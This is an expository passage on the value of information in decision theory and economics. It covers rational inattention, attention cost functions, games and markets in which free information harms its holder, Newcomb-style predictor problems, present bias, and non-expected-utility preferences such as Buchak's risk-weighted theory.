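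Rational inattention could explain why the overall price level responds slowly to events such as a change in interest rates, even though about half of US consumer prices outside housing last less than 3.7 months and the average change is about 10%. In a model that Maćkowiak and Wiederholt published in 2009, firms watch their own circumstances closely and almost ignore the economy as a whole, because their own circumstances vary far more. US data for different industries fit this account, since prices respond faster to industry-wide shocks, which are more volatile, than to economy-wide ones.

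However, this explanation needs the extra assumption that firms must attend to the two sources of change separately. A firm that could design any report would ask only for its total cost, and would then respond equally to both sources. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that results are similar if firms watch figures they already have, such as sales or the wage bill, because these mostly reflect the firm's own circumstances.

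Costly attention can also lead an agent to ignore some options. Matějka and McKay consider a traveller who can take a train worth 1/2 for certain, or a red or blue bus, each equally likely to be fast and worth 1 or slow and worth 0. If it is certain that exactly one bus is fast, the traveller tries only to find out which one and never takes the train. If the buses always run at the same speed, the traveller treats them as a single option. Between these two cases, the traveller may ignore the train even though both buses could be slow.

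Adding an option can make an agent more likely to choose one it previously ignored. When information costs 250 per nat, the agent in the worked example never takes the risky act. If it is also offered a bet that wins a very large sum when the risky act would fail and loses as much when the act would succeed, it has to find out which state it is in to use the bet safely. It can then take the risky act when it learns that the act would succeed. Ordinary models of noisy choice, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random error, rule out such an increase.

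### Attention in the field

When sales tax is added only at the till, many shoppers don't work out the full price beforehand. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2017), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, had 2,998 people buy household products in an online experiment that varied the size and visibility of the tax. On average, shoppers reacted to the usual taxes as if they were only 25% of their real size. Tripling the tax rates nearly doubled shoppers' attention to them.

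Rational inattention predicts the increase, because a larger tax makes a mistake more expensive. The low starting point is harder to explain. A shopper who knows roughly what sales tax usually is could allow for it from memory, without checking the rate, and be right on average. The theory can accommodate the result if shoppers start with mistaken beliefs, which Maćkowiak and colleagues allow, but then those beliefs explain much of the result.

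In the field experiment reported in *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) sent applications to employers and landlords and monitored how much effort they put into reading about each applicant. Employers inspected résumés less when the applicant had a name from a negatively stereotyped minority, while landlords sought more information about minority applicants. An aversion to reading about minorities would have reduced reading in both markets. The difference makes sense if people read more when the information could change their decision. Employers reject most applicants, so further details are unlikely to change their minds about one they already expect to be weak. Landlords in a slack market accept most applicants, so they read most about those they might turn down.

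In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, Wang (2026) estimates what attention costs workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. A worker deciding whether to accept the task "transcribe a five-minute interview" has to judge how hard the recording will be for her. The estimated cost of attention is close to zero when the description includes both what to do and how much of it there is. At the estimated costs, workers accept a task 2.6% of the time on average. Wang calculates that this would rise to 8.9% if the costs were halved and to 12.9% if workers had full information.

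Workers would also be less sensitive to pay if task descriptions were easier to assess. In Wang's calculations, halving the information cost lowers the wage elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in task-taking for each 1% rise in pay, from 0.287 to 0.068. Workers can see the pay without effort, so they have more reason to rely on pay when the rest of a description is hard to assess. These predictions come from a fitted model that uses mutual information to measure the information cost, so their accuracy depends on that assumption.

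### Is mutual information the right cost?

The case for mutual information starts from yes-or-no questions. Matějka and McKay point out that if an agent pays a fixed amount per question and asks them in the most efficient order, the expected cost is proportional to the reduction in entropy. But the agent in the worked example acquires 0.111 nats, about a sixth of a bit, and it is impossible to ask a sixth of a question, so the argument holds best as an average over many similar decisions.

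Repetition also helps agents with little capacity to spare solve the hard problem of deciding where to direct their attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues argue that people can learn a good strategy once and use it many times. For example, a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows where to look. But the theory probably doesn't describe a driver well when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins, because the driver hasn't had practice with that situation.

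A more serious objection is that mutual information ignores how similar the states are. Suppose a screen shows a hundred red and blue balls, and someone must say which color is in the majority. Telling 51 red balls from 49 is much harder than telling 90 from 10, yet if the prior probabilities and payoffs are the same, mutual information assigns both tasks the same cost. Equal costs would be reasonable if the number of red balls were printed on the screen, but not if the person has to judge by eye. Laboratory tests support this.

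Many economists have moved to a wider family called *posterior-separable* costs. Each belief the agent might end up with has its own cost, and the cost of a report is the average over those beliefs:

C = Σᵣ P(r) ψ(pᵣ),

where P(r) is the probability of verdict r, pᵣ is the agent's belief after it, and ψ gives the cost of arriving at that belief. Mutual information is the case in which ψ is λ times the fall in entropy. Other choices of ψ can make it more expensive to separate states that lie close together.

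de Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, show how an agent's choices would reveal a cost of this kind, provided it is smooth enough. One of their two conditions is that options which add nothing to either of two menus still add nothing when the menus are combined. The other is that every menu has an "ignorance equivalent", a single act that is worth as much as the whole menu with the chance to learn, and that adds nothing when it joins the menu. In the worked example at 91 per nat, this act pays about 42.8 in the good state and loses about 20.3 in the bad one. Taking it blind earns 4.9, exactly the net value of paying attention.

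Within this family, economists disagree about whether a second report should cost less than the first. Under mutual information, at 91 per nat, one 80% report costs 16.9 and a second, independent one costs only 11.2, because the first has already removed some of the uncertainty. In 2023, Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz proposed a cost function with *constant marginal cost*, under which each independent repetition of a test costs as much as the first. This suits a laboratory that pays in full for each trial, while mutual information is more plausible for a reader who can skim the second report because they already know much of what it contains.

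*Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026) offers a still wider class of costs, called *f-information*. Each state has its own distribution of signals, and the cost measures how far these distributions are from the single one that best approximates them all. The function f defines the distance. Some choices of f give mutual information or another posterior-separable cost. Others give costs that are not posterior-separable and let accuracy rise more slowly with rewards than mutual information predicts, as it often does in experiments on perception. In a version that deals with the coloured balls, the modeller groups similar states, and the agent first learns the group and then the state within it.

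Researchers have also studied whether an agent can lower the cost of acquiring the same information by learning in stages. Bloedel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bloedel and Weijie Zhong on information costs that cannot be reduced this way.

The choice of cost function often matters little, because agents attend more to what is more important under any reasonable one. But it can matter for policy. Wang cites a 2025 result by George-Marios Angeletos and Karthik Sastry that competitive markets with a full range of contracts are efficient if attention costs follow mutual information. Under some other costs, people would gain if the prices they have to read were simpler.

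### Why every refusal here is a refusal on cost

The agent in this theory can always choose to attend to nothing. It then takes the single best act regardless of the state, at no attention cost and with a gross value of zero. It will attend to something only if the gross value of doing so is at least as large as the cost. Since the cost is never negative, the gross value of the information it chooses to take in can't be negative either.

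The agent meets the premises of Good's theorem, so every report has a gross value of zero or more, including those it turns down. When λ is 91 per nat, the agent refuses the perfect report because it would earn 40 and cost 61. If λ fell to zero, the agent would refuse no report. It would accept the perfect report and be indifferent to the 55% report.

This result doesn't depend on mutual information, because the proof assumes only that learning nothing has zero cost and that no report has a negative cost. Both assumptions hold for the alternatives above. As de Oliveira and Mensch put it, "flexibility is never harmful" to such an agent. The agent also receives only what it asks for, so this form of the theory leaves out messages that take effort even to discard.

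The result concerns one agent's own payoff. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a model in which shocks to firms' markups over cost do more damage when firms respond to them quickly. Each firm gains from watching these shocks, but the economy does better if no firm watches them. The central bank's best policy is to make the shocks matter too little to be worth a firm's attention.

Rational inattention explains every refusal of information by the cost of attention, so anyone who fits the theory to a refusal will find a cost. Investors log in to their accounts less often after the market has fallen and when an index of expected volatility is high. Under the theory, greater uncertainty should make them look more often, so λ would have to rise on bad days to fit their behaviour, even though the balance is no harder to read. Maćkowiak and colleagues think that an "ostrich effect", the wish not to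 see bad news, is a likelier explanation. If so, these investors would refuse to look even if looking required no effort, and anyone estimating λ from their logins would mistake their dread for a cost of attention.

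## When does free information hurt because others react to it?

Good's theorem assumes that learning doesn't change the agent's available acts or the states of the world. But if other people see that the agent has learned something, or expect it to learn something, they may withdraw an offer or choose a different move. Free information can then leave the agent worse off than ignorance.

### Insurance that an announcement destroys

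Suppose one of two people will receive 100 tomorrow and the other will receive nothing, with each equally likely to get the money. Each person's utility is the square root of the money they end up with, so both dislike risk. If they agree today to split the 100, each is certain to get 50, which gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

Now suppose someone announces who will hold the 100 before they have signed anything. That person no longer has a reason to share. Before the announcement, each has an even chance of holding the 100, so each one's expected utility is ½ × √100 = 5, compared with √50 ≈ 7.07 from sharing. The announcement takes no money or effort to absorb, yet its gross value is −2.07 for both of them. Each would give up as much as 25 of the 50 to prevent it, because √25 is also 5.

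Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that a whole market of risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the state of the world before trading opens. The news would enrich people who happen to own claims on that state and impoverish the rest, and nobody can insure against that once the state is known.

The announcement does no harm if the two people sign first, because the lucky one already owes half to the other. Their contract is a *commitment*, which means it fixes how they will act whatever they learn later. Hirshleifer thinks it more reasonable to assume that people have already traded when news arrives. In that case, traders who only exchange goods have no reason to want or fear the news.

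News can also help people produce more, which may make up for the lost insurance. In the example, the announcement would have to let the lucky person turn the 100 into 200 for each person to expect to do as well as under sharing, since ½ × √200 is 7.07. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together. Public information helps people adjust to shocks on their own, but it restricts their trade in risk with each other. Where market insurance works better than self-protection, public information makes society worse off even if it is precise and free.

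Information that is valuable to one person who has it alone can be worthless when everyone receives it. Hirshleifer gives an example of a market in which all traders have the same holdings and an expected utility of 9.54. A trader who alone learns which state will occur can raise this to 10.21 by buying at the old prices, or to 10.88 by speculating and then publishing the news. If everyone learns the state at once, prices jump before anyone can profit, and expected utility stays at 9.54. The value of the public news is zero rather than negative because traders with identical holdings had no insurance to lose.

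Secrecy matters in a similar way for the two people with one prize between them. Suppose one of them secretly finds out who will get the 100. If he will, he refuses to share and gets a utility of 10. If she will, he signs the agreement to share and gets 7.07. His average is 8.54, so the information is worth 1.46 to him, at her expense. But if she knows that he has looked, she can infer from his willingness to sign that the 100 will be hers. She then refuses, and both are back to an average utility of 5.

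### A player who does better without the answer

Such losses can occur without risk aversion, as they do in a game by the economist Martin Osborne that Wheeler describes. Two players choose simultaneously, and the two possible states are equally likely. The table gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second, with Osborne's one free parameter set to 0.1.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
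|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, the column player chooses Left. Against Bottom, Left pays her 2, while Middle and Right each pay 3 half the time, an average of 1.5. Against Top, Left pays her 0.2, while Middle and Right each average 0.15. The row player can work this out, so he chooses Bottom, and both get 2.

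Now suppose she learns the state and he knows that she has. She will choose Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, because these beat Left whatever he does. Bottom would then give him 0, so he chooses Top for a certain 1, and she gets 0.3. The gross value of the information to her is −1.7.

She would gladly promise to ignore what she knows and play Left. He has no reason to believe her, since if he chose Bottom she would get 3 by breaking the promise and 2 by keeping it. Free disposal fails here even if she could forget the answer at will, because he would have to believe that she had forgotten it. Her payoff depends on what she knows and on what he thinks she knows:

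| | She doesn't know the state | She knows the state |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks she doesn't know | 2 | 3 |
| He thinks she knows | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Knowing the state helps her in both rows, as Good's theorem implies when his behaviour is fixed. She loses because he responds by moving from the first row to the second.

Wheeler connects the game to George Akerlof's 1970 study of used cars. Buyers who know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad ones may refuse to buy, for fear of paying a good car's price for a bad one. Dealers have addressed this by certifying their cars and offering warranties, which give buyers some of the dealers' knowledge. In principle, the market would also recover if dealers knew as little as their customers.

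Free information can make everyone worse off. Suppose two people name the colour of a card, the second after hearing the first. If they name the same colour, each wins 2 dollars. If they differ, whoever is right wins 6 dollars and the other wins nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player always names the other colour, and each wins 3 dollars on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each wins 2 dollars.

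Seeing a rival's move can also hurt the observer. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of two firms choosing how much of the same good to produce. Suppose the price is 120 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If the first firm knows that the second will see its output before choosing, it produces 60. The second firm's best response is then to produce 30, which earns it only 900. If the second firm could see the first's output secretly, it would lose nothing, because both firms would still produce 40.

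Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that, generically, every game can have a negative marginal value of information, meaning that some small change to the game gives a player more information and a lower payoff. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the change may adjust any feature of the game unless the modeller restricts it. They also measure information by mutual information, which doesn't track value even for a lone agent. In the earlier gamble with a possible loss of only 20, the worthless strict report has slightly higher mutual information than the useful lenient one. The harm in Osborne's game is different, because knowing the state is also more informative than not knowing it under Blackwell's ordering.

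### Does secret knowledge ever hurt?

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to how these examples compare two equilibria (situations where no player would gain by changing only their own choice). The equilibrium where a player is ignorant and the one where she is informed belong to different games, and Neyman argues that a proper comparison must place both in one larger game. In that game, a player can't be worse off when she is the only one whose information improves.

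Suppose that in Osborne's game the column player learns the state with probability q, and the row player can't see whether she has. Bottom gives him 2 if she is ignorant and 0 if she knows, an average of 2(1 − q), while Top always gives him 1. If q is below one half, he chooses Bottom, and she gets 2 if she is ignorant and 3 if she knows. If q is above one half, he chooses Top, and she gets 0.2 if she is ignorant and 0.3 if she knows. He has to make the same choice whether or not she knows, so she always does better when she knows.

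Raising q from 0.4 to 0.6 still hurts her, even on the occasions when she learns nothing. It is his suspicion that costs her.

Even so, accepting an offer in private isn't always safe. Suppose the row player knows that someone has offered her the answer, but can't see whether she took it. She gains by taking it whatever he does, so he will assume that she has and choose Top. To get her payoff of 2 back, she would have to refuse where he could see it, or the offer itself would have to be secret. Neyman's result therefore explains the harm but doesn't remove it, because many real offers of information are public, and an agent that receives one still has to choose between two different games.

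In a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information can't hurt its holder even if the opponent knows she has it. Each player's equilibrium payoff is the most she can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does, and she can still guarantee that much by ignoring the information. The column player in Osborne's game had no such guarantee, because her payoff of 2 depended on the row player's willingness to risk Bottom. Information can also be safe when players' interests coincide. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues describe a class of games in which all players benefit from having more information, roughly those where one outcome is best for all of them. Information can hurt in games between these two extremes, where players gain from each other's cooperation but would exploit it if they knew more.

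### A free sample that harms the buyer

Someone who sells information can profit from this kind of harm. In *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (Milchtaich, 2026), the seller gives some information away and then charges for more. The seller cares only about revenue, not about what anyone does with the information.

A prosecutor wants a conviction, which is worth 1 to him, and the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The probability is now 80%, so the judge would convict and the prosecutor would pay nothing for an investigation. Suppose there are 100 such cases and 80 of the defendants are guilty. The seller investigates unasked and announces "innocent" for all 20 innocent defendants and for 19 guilty ones chosen at random. In those 39 cases, the probability of guilt falls to 19 in 39, just under half, so the judge would acquit.

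The prosecutor now has a reason to buy. The seller offers a second report, which will point to guilt in all 19 of the guilty cases and in 19 of the 20 innocent ones. A report of guilt brings the probability of guilt back to exactly 50%, and the judge convicts. The second report therefore produces convictions in 38 of the 39 cases, so the prosecutor will pay up to 38/39 for it. Averaged over the 100 cases, the seller earns 0.38 per case instead of nothing. The prosecutor's payoff falls from 1 to 0.61, and buying the second report doesn't improve it, because the price equals the report's full value. With finer tuning, the seller can bring its revenue arbitrarily close to 0.4.

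The example assumes that everyone initially assigns the same probability to guilt, and that the judge sees every report and knows how the seller produced it. It also assumes that the seller captures the whole value of the second report, though Milchtaich notes that a fixed share would lead to the same analysis. The most important assumption is that the prosecutor cannot decline the sample, because the seller can give it directly to the judge. If he could decline it, he would, and his refusal would reveal nothing because he knows no more about the case than the judge does. He must also believe that each offer is the last. A seller who could keep surprising him with new samples could extract an unlimited amount, which Milchtaich considers not very realistic.

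A seller can't gain this way from a buyer who only has her own decision to make. Milchtaich proves that the seller never gains more from a sample than the buyer directly loses from it. When a person decides alone, her best available payoff is a convex function of her belief, so a sample can't lower it on average, and the seller therefore can't gain. The prosecutor's payoff isn't convex. It jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of guilt reaches 50%, because the judge, rather than the prosecutor, acts on the belief.

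The shared starting probability also matters here. Milchtaich cites 2026 work by Mora and Rodriguez in which the free part can raise the seller's revenue and benefit the buyer when the two start with different probabilities.

Partial information can lower profits even when full information would raise them. In another of Milchtaich's examples, two investors each choose between two firms, only one of which will succeed. The successful firm yields a profit of 1, which they split if both chose it. With no information, each picks at random, at least one of them is right three-quarters of the time, and their joint profit averages 0.75. If a hint makes one firm's chance of success two-thirds, both choose that firm, and the average falls to 0.67. Full information would raise it to 1. The investors would therefore pay up to 0.25 for full information before the hint and 0.33 after it, so someone selling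 full information gains by giving the hint away first.

The seller could also threaten to publish damaging information, and charge for silence as well as for the useful report. Milchtaich shows that this always earns the seller at least as much as giving a free sample. Hirshleifer's traders would be vulnerable to such a threat because they would pay an outsider to say nothing before the market opens.

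### Predictors who react in advance

A person who can predict what an agent will do with information can react before the agent has it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has put the $1 million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone.

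Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what to do. Let K stand for the things that the act can't influence, such as what is already in the box. Both theories then add up the payoff of act A over the possibilities for K, but they weight it differently:

Evidential: Σ P(K | A) u(K, A)

Causal: Σ P(K) u(K, A)

The evidential theory treats the act as evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking only that box and $11,000 for taking both. The causal theory treats the contents as fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the box contains.

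Suppose the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, the choice can no longer be evidence about them, so the agent takes both boxes whether the million is there or not. The predictor has foreseen this and has probably left the opaque box empty. By the evidential agent's calculation, looking lowers the expected payoff from $990,000 to $11,000. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a version in which the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays a dollar, and an evidential agent pays. A causal agent takes both boxes with or without looking, so the gross value of looking is zero for that agent, who would not pay even a dollar to avoid it.

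Critics have long accused evidential theory of recommending the ostrich's policy of avoiding bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they don't think the payment is the best evidence for this. It stops the agent's later self from making what the agent already regards as a mistake, and an agent able to commit to taking one box would not need to pay. They find another case more damaging, in which a prisoner's captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him, and a red light suggests that they will. For a dollar he can rig the light to show red in any later round, after which he will forget having paid. Under evidential theory he should pay, because a light that may be rigged is weaker evidence of torture. Yet paying neither prevents the torture nor affects any later decision. Their calculation depends on a disputed view of how to reason when one doesn't know which round it is.

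Causal agents can have reason to refuse information too. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines an agent who must choose between a black box and a white one, and who can first look out of the window to see if it's raining. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look, she put 1 dollar in the black box and nothing in the white. If she expected the agent not to look, she put 2 dollars in the white box and nothing in the black. The agent at first considers both predictions equally likely.

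An agent who doesn't look will take the white box, which on the initial probabilities is worth ½ × 2 = 1 dollar. An agent who looks will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box, worth ½ × 1 = 50 cents. On the causal theory, the agent therefore shouldn't look. The same is true on the evidential theory, but the loss is calculated differently. With a nearly perfect predictor, looking is a sign of getting 1 dollar and not looking is a sign of getting 2. The weather is irrelevant to the boxes, so the agent's choice changes because the agent knows they have looked, whatever the weather turns out to be.

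Derek Parfit described a case in which causal and evidential decision theory both recommend a choice that leads to disaster. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once she is there. Suppose her life is worth a million dollars to her and the driver's predictions are right 99% of the time. Once she sees that she has arrived, paying can neither help cause her rescue nor give her any more evidence of it. Agents who follow either theory would therefore keep the money, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert.

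| Policy | Payoff in town | Payoff in the desert | Chance of reaching town | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what is best given what she sees | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Pay if in town | 999,000 | 0 | 99% | 989,010 |

The first policy is at least as good after each observation, and worse overall. To see where Good's proof breaks down, let v(a, r) be the expected payoff of act a after observation r, and let a* be some fixed act, here paying. For every observation,

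maxₐ v(a, r) ≥ v(a*, r).

Good's proof weights both sides by the chance of each observation and adds them up. This preserves the inequality only if the chances are the same on both sides. Here they depend on the policy. If P₁(r) is the chance of observation r for an agent who always does what is best given the observation, and P₀(r) the chance for one who always does a*, it is possible that

Σᵣ P₁(r) maxₐ v(a, r) < Σᵣ P₀(r) v(a*, r).

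The proof still works when an act is evidence about the state, provided the agent uses the right conditional probabilities, but it fails when a future act affects, or is evidence about, which observation the agent will make.

The two theories disagree again if the hitchhiker has to decide whether to pay before she can see where she is. An evidential agent would pay, since deciding to pay is a sign that the driver has rescued her, and so she would rather not see the town first. For a causal agent, the blindfold has no value, because the driver has already chosen and paying could only lose her money. But she would bind herself to pay if she could do it before the driver decided, because the promise would then cause the rescue.

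A third theory, functional decision theory, holds that an agent's way of deciding influences the prediction, even when her act comes too late to do so. An agent who follows it pays on arrival and loses nothing by seeing the town. Causal decision theorists object, as Isaacs and Levinstein note, that the theory relies on the wrong counterfactuals, because by the time the hitchhiker reaches town, she is safe whether she pays or not.

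## When does free information hurt through the agent's own response?

An agent with no rivals or predictors can still lose by learning something for free. Good's proof assumes that after learning it, she will choose as her earlier self would want her to. This assumption can fail if her priorities change in the meantime, if the rule she follows ranks the options differently once she knows more, or if she reasons badly. Information can also hurt her even when she chooses well, because knowing a fact may be unpleasant in itself.

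### A later self with different priorities

Suppose an indulgence will give a person 1 unit of pleasure tomorrow and harm her later, by 1.5 units with probability 0.4 or 3 units with probability 0.6. She always counts future pleasure and harm at half their size. Today both lie ahead, so she halves both and wants to abstain, whichever size the harm is. Tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate, so she will halve only the harm.

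| What she knows tomorrow | Value of indulging to tomorrow's self | What she does | Value of indulging to today's self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | Abstains | −0.7 |
| The harm is 1.5 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | Indulges | −0.25 |
| The harm is 3 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Abstains | −1 |

If she learns nothing, tomorrow's self abstains, as today's self wants. If she learns the size of the harm, she indulges 40% of the time, so the information, though free and accurate, has a gross value to today's self of −0.4 × 0.25 = −0.10. It is worth +0.10 to tomorrow's self, because she learns when she can indulge without regretting it by her own standards. Refusing the information today therefore works only if tomorrow's self can't look it up.

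If today's self can commit to making the indulgence unavailable tomorrow, learning about the harm can't change what tomorrow's self does, so the gross value of the information rises to zero. A more flexible commitment can make the information useful. Suppose the harm is 0.5 with probability 0.2, 1.5 with probability 0.2 and 3 with probability 0.6. Without a commitment, learning the harm leads tomorrow's self to indulge in the two milder cases. Today's self gains 0.05 from the first and loses 0.05 from the second, so the information is worth nothing to her. If she can bind herself to indulge only when the harm is below 1, she keeps the gain of 0.05 and avoids the loss.

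Whether she should look also depends on what she already believes. Suppose the chance of severe harm in the original example is 20% instead of 60%. Without more information, tomorrow's self would indulge. Learning that the harm is severe would stop her, so the information is worth 0.20 to today's self. Its value becomes negative once the chance of severe harm exceeds one in three. If she could collect free evidence a little at a time, she should continue only while that chance is below a third.

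*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies this kind of stopping in a person modeled as a series of selves. She can learn through free sampling how much her consumption harms her future welfare, but she can't commit to what she will consume or learn later. In some equilibria, each self stops learning once she reaches certain beliefs. Every such equilibrium is better for all the selves than the one in which they learn everything. A person who knows that she gives her future welfare half weight is therefore right to refuse the information, even if one thinks that weighting is a fault.

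People with the same preferences can also use ignorance to indulge, whereas in the indulgence example it restrains them. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of subjects chose to ignore free information about calories, and at-risk subjects consumed significantly more calories as a result. In the accompanying model, present-biased people would feel guilty about eating a meal they knew to be harmful, so they avoid finding out whether it is.

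### Preferences that violate independence

Good's agent maximises expected utility. One axiom behind that rule is *independence*, which implies that if two gambles pay the same prize in some event, the size of that prize shouldn't affect which gamble the agent prefers. Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which most people violate it. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

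| | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but D to C. C and D are A and B with a million added to each when the number is above 11, so an agent who obeys independence and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, that permits the common preferences. An agent starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For prizes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, a gamble is worth

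u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(x₃)) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² gives less weight to uncertain improvements. If her utility is the square root of the prize in millions, A is worth 0.022, B 0.012, C 0.992 and D 1. She therefore prefers A to B and D to C, which are the common preferences.

Before she chooses between C and D, someone offers to tell her, for free, whether the number is above 11. If it is, C and D pay the same. If it isn't, she faces a choice between 1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of 5 million. At that point she would value the gamble at 1.85 and the certain million at 1, so she would take the gamble. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing C, which she considers worse than D before hearing the answer. She would give up about 15,000 dollars of her certain million to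 choose without hearing it.

Only the partial answer hurts her. If she could learn the exact number, she would do better than D by taking the million when it was 1 and the 5 million when it was between 2 and 11. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) connects choices like Allais's with a preference for having uncertainty resolved all at once, and cites experiments in which people seem more averse to risk when it resolves gradually.

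Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any violation of independence leads an agent to avoid information in some choice. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why this happens when the violation reverses a preference. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers "Y if it rains, otherwise Z" to "X if it rains, otherwise Z". If she learns whether it rains before choosing, she will pick X when it rains and end up with the combination she likes less. She would therefore pay a little to choose before she learns about the rain.

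According to Neth, Wakker takes this as proof that violating independence is irrational, and Buchak regards the negative value of information as a serious drawback of her own theory. A bookmaker who knew the agent's preferences could charge her for not telling her the answer. Ahmed and Salow collect several replies. One is that such bookmakers don't exist, and that an agent could avoid them if they did. Another is that she isn't wasting her money, because if she hears the answer she won't choose D when it matters, so she could never have had D without paying. Some theorists, such as Edward McClennen, deny that she has to treat her later choice as beyond her control. If she can stick to her plan of taking D, hearing the answer won't hurt her.

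Ahmed and Salow also warn against defending independence on the grounds that free evidence is obviously good. Evidence that doesn't settle a question can move an agent's confidence away from the truth as well as towards it. Expected utility theory implies that the benefits always outweigh this risk, but someone who gives more weight to bad outcomes may disagree. In the example, the agent who listens takes a one-in-a-hundred chance of going home with nothing. Given how she weighs risk, she is right to refuse. Good's theorem can't settle whether she should weigh risk that way, because that is the question independence was meant to answer.

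Kinney and Bright (2021), in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, apply Buchak's theory to people at the top of unequal societies who remain ignorant of the inequality. They cite a 2016 Pew poll in which 50% of white Americans and 88% of Black Americans believed that the police treat Black people less fairly than white people. Risk-weighting could explain why someone would refuse to hear the evidence, but the poll doesn't show that anyone did, because a respondent who had never spent time on the subject would give the same answer.

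### When learning makes probabilities less precise

Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information"*, points out that Wakker's argument assumes agents can compare any two lotteries. An agent with *imprecise probabilities* may be unable to compare some of them. She has a set of probability functions instead of one, because her evidence doesn't justify a single number.

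Bradley and Steele imagine two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent may accept a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the marbles are divided, the overall chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 and she should accept it.

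Now suppose she can first learn, for free, which urn the coin selected. Either urn might contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles. Whichever urn it is, learning this widens her probability for black from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect known as *dilation*. The expected payoff of the bet widens from 1 to a range from −1 to 3.

Her next choice depends on her decision rule. Under *gamma-maximin*, an agent chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. She therefore declines the bet after hearing about either urn, because its lowest expected payoff is −1 and declining is worth 0. Before hearing, she can foresee that she will get 0 if she listens and can expect 1 if she doesn't. The gross value of the information is therefore −1, and the rule requires her to pay any amount below 1 to avoid it. If she could commit to betting regardless of what she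 heard, she would still expect 1, and listening would do no harm.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better according to every probability function in the set. They compare the functions to members of a committee. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that all the white ones are. Once they know the urn, they disagree about the bet, so the committee may accept or decline it. Mrs Black can't predict which it will do. She calculates that the expected result of learning could be −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee chooses for each urn. Not learning is worth 1, minus whatever the committee pays to avoid the information. Since neither option is clearly better, the rule permits the committee to pay but doesn't require it.

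They prove that this holds in general. By Good's theorem, each member expects to do at least as well by learning as by staying ignorant if the committee then always follows that member's advice. The committee might do so, because the rule permits every act that some member thinks best. Therefore no member can rank learning below ignorance in every possible case, and the rule never excludes learning.

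Bradley and Steele start with three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise probabilities are rational, and every plausible rule for using them sometimes allows such payments. They keep the last two and weaken the first, concluding that a decision theory may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but should never require her to. They don't expect to find a rule that forbids such avoidance altogether. An agent who departs from standard theory must give up either independence, as under gamma-maximin, or the ability to rank every pair of options.

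The weakened claim favours the permissive rule over gamma-maximin, but it gives the agent little protection. She may still pay to avoid information of this kind every time someone offers it, without ever violating the rule. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, whom Neth quotes, object to such theories because they rationalise an aversion to information that most economists would consider "absurd or irrational".

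### An agent who doubts her own reasoning

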